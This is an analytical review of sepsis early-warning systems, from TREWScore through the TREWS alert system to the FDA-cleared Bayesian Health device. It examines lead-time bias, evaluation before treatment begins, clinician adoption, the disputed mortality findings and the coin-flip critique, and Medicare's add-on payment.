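Another reason to be cautious about the lead times is that a single crossing of the threshold counts as a detection. The longer a patient stays before going into shock, the more chances the score has to cross, and the further ahead of shock the first crossing can come. An alarm that ignored the patient and had a 1% chance of going off each hour would still catch 70% of patients who go into shock 120 hours after admission, with a median lead time of 77 hours. Real data show something similar. When Tan and colleagues tested two versions of their network on Boston patients, both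 had a median lead time of 35 hours, though one had an AUC of 0.75 and the other 0.60. They warn that a very long lead time may reflect a risk score that was high for days or a single early spike.

The AUC and specificity partly correct for this, because a random alarm would go off for the other patients too. How much they correct for it depends on which patients stay longer. In Tuttle's hospitals, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours and those with it 6.8 days, which left little time for false alarms and made the model look better than it was. In the Boston intensive care units, the bias may have made the model look worse. If the Utrecht figures are right, patients who went into shock typically did so in less than a day, while the median stay was 2.2 days, so patients who never went into shock had more time to set off a false alarm.

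Henry and colleagues suggested a stricter rule that flags a patient only after the score has stayed above the threshold for a period such as eight hours. This would stop brief spikes from triggering warnings, but it would delay every warning by at least eight hours. The paper gives no results for this rule.

### Warnings before treatment begins

A flag is most useful when it reaches doctors before they suspect the infection themselves. The 2015 test counted any flag raised before shock, including flags on patients whom staff were already treating for sepsis. Some patients must have been in that group, because the definition of shock required that they had already received fluids.

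Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much this can matter. They tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and moved the cut-off for predictions earlier in two steps. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that staff had begun to act.

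| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before staff began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had begun to act before the patient met the criteria. The result in the last row is no better than chance, though part of the drop probably comes from the shorter records. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. The model therefore had little data on the patients with sepsis before they met the criteria, and few chances to give them a high score.

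Doctors may want to act earlier still. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the 2016 definition of sepsis.

Kamran's result does not directly apply to TREWScore, a different model for a later stage of the illness that often gave its first flag well before shock. The closest evidence is from Liu's team, which found that 56% of patients who later developed shock had received neither vasopressors nor adequate fluids when its models first warned of it. These figures do not cover antibiotics, which doctors often start first. Henry and colleagues did not report how many of TREWScore's correct flags came before staff had ordered cultures, antibiotics or fluids, so we can't tell from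 their test how often doctors would have learned something new from the score.

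## From TREWScore to the TREWS alert system

After the 2015 paper, the Johns Hopkins group developed a hospital alert system called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Its name comes from the paper's title, but it uses a different model from TREWScore. One hospital switched it on in its emergency department in November 2017 and in its other units in March 2018. By May 2019, five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington, D.C., were using it.

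### A new model for more kinds of patient

TREWScore predicted septic shock in patients already in intensive care. TREWS screens for sepsis and also covers emergency departments and ordinary wards. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) lists its inputs as laboratory results, vital signs, clinical notes, and each patient's history of illness, procedures and medication. The team left antibiotics out of the medication history because an antibiotic order usually means a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that used it would often add nothing to what the doctor knew.

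The team trained the model on five years of records from three hospitals, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022). Sepsis varies between patients, and the training method finds several forms of it in the data. The method also allows for other illnesses that resemble sepsis in the record. Someone with chronic kidney disease, for example, can have high creatinine for years, which a simple rule would count as new organ failure. Other components handle missing data and suppress alerts that are likely to be unreliable.

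All five hospitals used the same model, but each had its own threshold for a flag. Before each launch, the team ran the model on that hospital's past records and chose the threshold that would have caught 80% of its sepsis cases. This corrects for a hospital whose patients score higher or lower overall, but not for a blood test that the hospital rarely orders, which was one of the problems when another team tested a successor to TREWScore in Amsterdam.

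### Waiting for organ dysfunction

The 2015 paper presented TREWScore mainly as a way to give warning before any organ had failed. The version installed at the first hospital to use TREWS gave up part of that early warning by delaying each alert until the patient's record contained a sign of organ dysfunction. The delay was a response to early feedback to the developers from the hospital's clinicians and its quality and safety team.

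Henry, Kornfield and colleagues explain that doctors wanted to check an alert against what they could see at the bedside, and that treatment guidelines tell them to act on specific symptoms. A doctor called to a patient hours before any symptom appears finds nothing to confirm the alert, and may take the next one less seriously.

With that delay, this version could hardly predict sepsis, as now defined, before it began. It could still flag a patient whose failing organ nobody had noticed or connected with an infection. The older screening rules required much the same signs, so any advantage over them probably came more from distinguishing sepsis from conditions that resemble it than from alerting earlier. The paper describes the delay only at this hospital, and the other four may have used a different setting.

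### From flag to decision

When a patient's risk crosses the threshold, an icon appears next to the patient's name in the EHR. The alert doesn't open a pop-up window or set off a pager, and staff can keep working without responding. A nurse may look at the alert first and pass it on if the patient has signs of a new or worsening infection or an altered mental state. A "provider", meaning a physician or an advanced practice provider such as a nurse practitioner, makes the decision.

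Clicking the icon opens a page with the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, the measurements the model used, and the status of any sepsis treatment. Stars mark the measurements that affected the estimated risk most. To choose them, the software replaces each value in turn with the average for all patients and recalculates the risk. If replacing a breathing rate of 30 would lower the risk from 40% to 25%, and replacing the temperature would lower it only to 39%, the breathing rate is more likely to get a star.

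The provider then confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information is available, and can also order treatment from the same page.

The hospital's previous alert was a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met two SIRS criteria and one criterion for organ dysfunction. One physician called it "irritating" because it kept prompting doctors to order another lactate test even after they had ruled out sepsis. The hospital turned it off when it introduced TREWS.

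### How clinicians responded

Henry, Adams and colleagues followed the system at all five hospitals until March 2020. They later identified the patients with sepsis by running a computer search of the records for a suspected infection and related organ dysfunction within 48 hours of each other.

| | Encounters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Screened by TREWS | 469,419 | |
| Had sepsis, by the later search | 9,805 | 2.1% of those screened |
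| Flagged | 31,591 | 6.7% of those screened |
| Flagged and had sepsis | 8,033 | 82% of those with sepsis |
| Flagged and evaluated by a provider | 28,243 | 89% of those flagged |
| Confirmed by the provider | 10,644 | 38% of those evaluated |
| Confirmed and had sepsis | 5,388 | 51% of those confirmed |

The 82% sensitivity is close to the 80% the team had aimed for when setting the thresholds, so the model identified about the same share of cases in use as it had on old records. The figure includes patients whose doctors had ordered antibiotics before the alert. To study the effect on treatment, the researchers excluded those patients, along with any who had an alert before they had an emergency bed or who received no antibiotics in the 24 hours after the alert. That left 3,775 patients, fewer than half of the sepsis patients TREWS had flagged.

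The response rate of 89% is high compared with the 6 to 45% that the researchers cite for earlier alert systems, and TREWS did not force anyone to answer. Providers evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour and 73% within three. Those who worked in emergency departments or had recently dealt with another alert were the most likely to respond in time. Responses were less likely when the unit had had many alerts in the previous day.

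The 38% is the share of evaluated alerts for which a provider agreed that the patient had sepsis at that moment. It is harder to interpret because about half of those patients did not meet the criteria in the later search. By the search criteria, about 25% of all flagged encounters involved sepsis. Neither standard is perfect, since the provider had the alert on the screen when deciding, and the search can misclassify a record.

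Providers also dismissed alerts on patients who did have sepsis. They dismissed the alerts for 712 of the 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts had a response within three hours and who later received a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Dismissals were more common during evening and night shifts and when key symptoms were absent, although doctors might most need an alert for patients without typical symptoms.

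Patients whose provider confirmed the alert within three hours had their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than other sepsis patients with an alert, after adjustment for recorded differences. Some of this gap arises because a doctor who confirms sepsis is usually about to prescribe antibiotics, while one who dismisses the alert sees less reason to.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at the first hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All of them preferred TREWS to the old pop-up. They described it as a "second pair of eyes" that helped them decide whom to see next, but they still made the diagnosis themselves. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought that it checked measurements against fixed limits, but this did not deter them. They relied instead on their own experience with the alerts, colleagues' recommendations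 and published validation. Some worried that colleagues would stop thinking for themselves, or that regulators would use such systems to impose treatment when a doctor disagreed. They said they would want evidence from a clinical trial, or to have seen patients whose dismissed alerts proved right, before acting on an alert in a patient without symptoms.

The 20 interviewees were volunteers from one hospital, all with at least six months' experience with the system. The interviewers were members of the research team. Clinicians who disliked TREWS may have been less willing to take part.

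### Deaths after prompt and late confirmation

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied deaths in a larger set of 590,736 encounters at the same five hospitals. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before their first antibiotic. Providers confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 patients, of whom 14.6% died in hospital. They confirmed it later, dismissed it or ignored it for the other 2,657, of whom 19.2% died. Adjusting for the patients' condition and medical history reduced the difference from 4.6 to 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The relative reduction is 18.2% in the paper's results table but 18.7% in its abstract. The abstract's figure is close to a separate result in the table about antibiotic timing.

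All of these patients were in hospitals with TREWS and had an alert, so the study compares two responses to an alert rather than hospitals with and without the system. Suppose TREWS had no effect and flagged 100 patients. Sixty have obvious pneumonia, which doctors would have treated at once anyway, and 6 of them die. The other 40 have vague symptoms that puzzle their doctors, and 8 die. If doctors promptly confirm the 60 obvious cases and hesitate over the rest, mortality is 10% after prompt confirmation and 20% otherwise, even though the same patients would have died without TREWS.

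Statistical adjustment removes such a difference only if the record contains whatever made the cases obvious. The comparison could also underestimate the benefit of TREWS, because a doctor may notice the icon and treat the patient without filling in the page. That patient would then count in the comparison group despite having benefited from TREWS.

Restricting the analysis to patients who received antibiotics after the alert makes some sense, because an alert can't speed up treatment that has already begun. But whether a patient receives antibiotics may depend on how the provider responds to the alert. Some patients whose alerts went unanswered will not have received antibiotics in time to qualify, so the comparison group excludes them. If they were mild cases who recovered anyway, excluding them makes the comparison group look sicker and TREWS look better, but if they died untreated, the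 analysis misses deaths that a prompt response might have prevented.

The results do not support the title of Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*. The article also repeats a claim from a company press release that TREWS cut false alerts tenfold. At the first hospital, at least, the researchers had no records of the old alerts to compare with TREWS.

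### The coin-flip criticism

Within weeks, Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), a group from San Diego and Atlanta, challenged the mortality result in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*. They argued that doctors who confirmed an alert promptly had often already begun to investigate sepsis, and that this could explain the better outcomes. To show how, they invented an alert that used no information about the patient. Using records of more than 650,000 emergency visits in two health systems, they simulated repeated coin flips starting at triage and set off the alert at the first head. They then placed 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 in a "study arm", as if a provider had confirmed the alert, and everyone else in a control arm.

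In the first health system, 3.3% of patients in the study arm died, compared with 6.4% in the control arm. In the second, 3.6% and 5.1% died. Patients in the study arm also received antibiotics about two hours sooner. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and severity, but disappeared once they adjusted for whether a lactate result was present. A random alert had appeared to save lives because an early lactate test is a sign that staff are already looking for sepsis.

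Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the 'coin flip model'*, replied that real providers would soon ignore a random alert, and that the link between lactate tests and confirmation was much weaker in the TREWS data than in the simulation. They also defended counting time from the alert rather than from triage. They argued that an alert at triage would often come too soon to be accurate, so triage is not a realistic starting point for measuring how quickly doctors recognize sepsis.

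They then repeated the analysis with the missing variables, including how busy the unit was and whether staff had already ordered lactate tests, blood cultures or fluids. The difference in mortality fell from 3.3 to 2.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 4.52), which is a relative reduction in mortality of about 15%.

| Ordered in the 24 hours before the alert | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
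|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood culture | 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

The reply answers the specific charge, since most of the difference remained. But the new figures also confirm that doctors who responded promptly had more often begun to act before the alert. Across both groups, staff had already ordered a blood culture for 63% of the patients, so for many of them TREWS can't have been the first hint of infection, even though antibiotics had not yet begun. The TREWS researchers acknowledge that nobody can measure a doctor's suspicion directly, so adjusting for orders removes only part of its effect. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, calls the association clinically relevant but notes that the clinicians' responses were not randomized.

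Both sides had commercial interests. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded Healcisio, a university startup. Saria founded and holds equity in Bayesian Health, which sells the Hopkins technology. A licence agreement entitles Saria, Henry and Johns Hopkins University to part of the revenue, and the university also owns equity in the company.

A randomized trial would avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning which hospitals, wards or patients have a working alert. No such trial of TREWS appears to have been published. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of 11 studies, includes TREWS as a cohort study. Of the three studies that looked at outcomes in practice, only one was a randomized trial, and it tested a different alert, in Thailand. With that alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival,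 compared with about 60% without it. Adams and colleagues themselves called for large randomized trials. Mark Sendak, a physician who works on a rival system at Duke University, told Scientific American that studies should ideally also involve outside partners with no stake in the result.

### The device the FDA cleared

On April 30, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, software that shows a "Sepsis Risk High" flag in the EHR. The company had to show that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which makes a single prediction for patients a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. Bayesian Health's device instead continuously monitors all adult patients in acute care.

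The validation study covered 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. A computer first picked out the encounters with no sign of infection and organ dysfunction, and physicians reviewed the rest to decide who had sepsis and when it began. According to the FDA's summary (2026), the device flagged 185 of the 233 encounters with sepsis, a sensitivity of 79.4% (95% confidence interval 74.2 to 84.6). It did not flag 6,715 of the 7,499 encounters without sepsis, a specificity of 89.5% (88.8 to 90.2).

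The study plan required the lower ends of the confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity to exceed 80%, and only specificity met that requirement. According to the summary, the device's overall performance, including the accuracy of individual flags, was still enough to establish equivalence, given that sepsis is rarer among all patients than among those doctors already suspect of having it.

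A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so the sensitivity doesn't show how often the device gave advance warning. The summary also reports no lead time. Healthcare Dive quotes a company claim that the system detects sepsis nearly two to 48 hours sooner than traditional methods.

Of the device's 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct. This figure can't be compared directly with the 38% in the adoption study because the two percentages measure different things.

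| What was counted | What made it correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated TREWS alerts, 2018–2020 | A provider confirmed sepsis | 38% |
| All encounters flagged by TREWS, 2018–2020 | The later computer search found sepsis | 25% |
| Encounters flagged by the device | Reviewers found sepsis, with a flag within 24 hours of onset | 19% |
| Individual flags from the device | Reviewers found sepsis, with that flag within 24 hours of onset | 11.7% |

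The 25% and 19% are calculated from the published counts. The 19% leaves out any encounters with sepsis in which the device raised flags only at the wrong time. The share is lower for individual flags, at 11.7%, partly because a patient without sepsis can set off several. That figure is the most relevant one for a nurse who has to deal with every flag. The 25% and 19% are more comparable with each other, but they come from different hospitals and different definitions of sepsis, so the gap between them does not show that the device is less accurate than the earlier system.

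It is also unclear how much of the earlier system the device contains. Medical Device Network calls it a "portion of the TREWS platform". The FDA summary lists 115 inputs, including the patient's main complaint on arrival, but does not mention the clinical notes that TREWS used. The algorithm may have changed in other ways since the mortality study, so the study's results can't be assumed to apply to the cleared device.

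### Paying for the alerts

Healthcare Dive reports that Cleveland Clinic, MemorialCare in California and the University of Rochester have used Bayesian Health's system. Saria, now the company's chief executive, argued in the 2026 NEJM AI podcast episode *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care* that good performance on past records is only a first step. She said that whether a system reaches patients also depends on tests in live use, its fit with clinicians' work, their willingness to use it, continued monitoring and a way to pay for it.

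Bayesian Health (2026) announced on September 2 that Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, had approved an add-on payment for the device. Such payments give hospitals extra money for using certain new technologies. The company's announcement is the only source used here for the approval. In a fact sheet, CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, said it expects new-technology payments to rise by about $779 million in fiscal 2027 across all products.

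Medicare could approve the payment without finding that the device improved patients' health. The FDA had designated it a "breakthrough" device in 2023, and such devices could use an alternative pathway that did not require evidence of substantial clinical improvement, according to Ropes & Gray's *CMS and FDA Propose Major Changes for Breakthrough Devices* (2026). Becker's *CMS repeals breakthrough device fast track for new tech payments* reports that 16 of the 19 payments approved for 2027 came through this pathway. Medicare has since closed it, and applicants for fiscal 2028 onwards must show that their product is a substantial clinical improvement over existing treatments.
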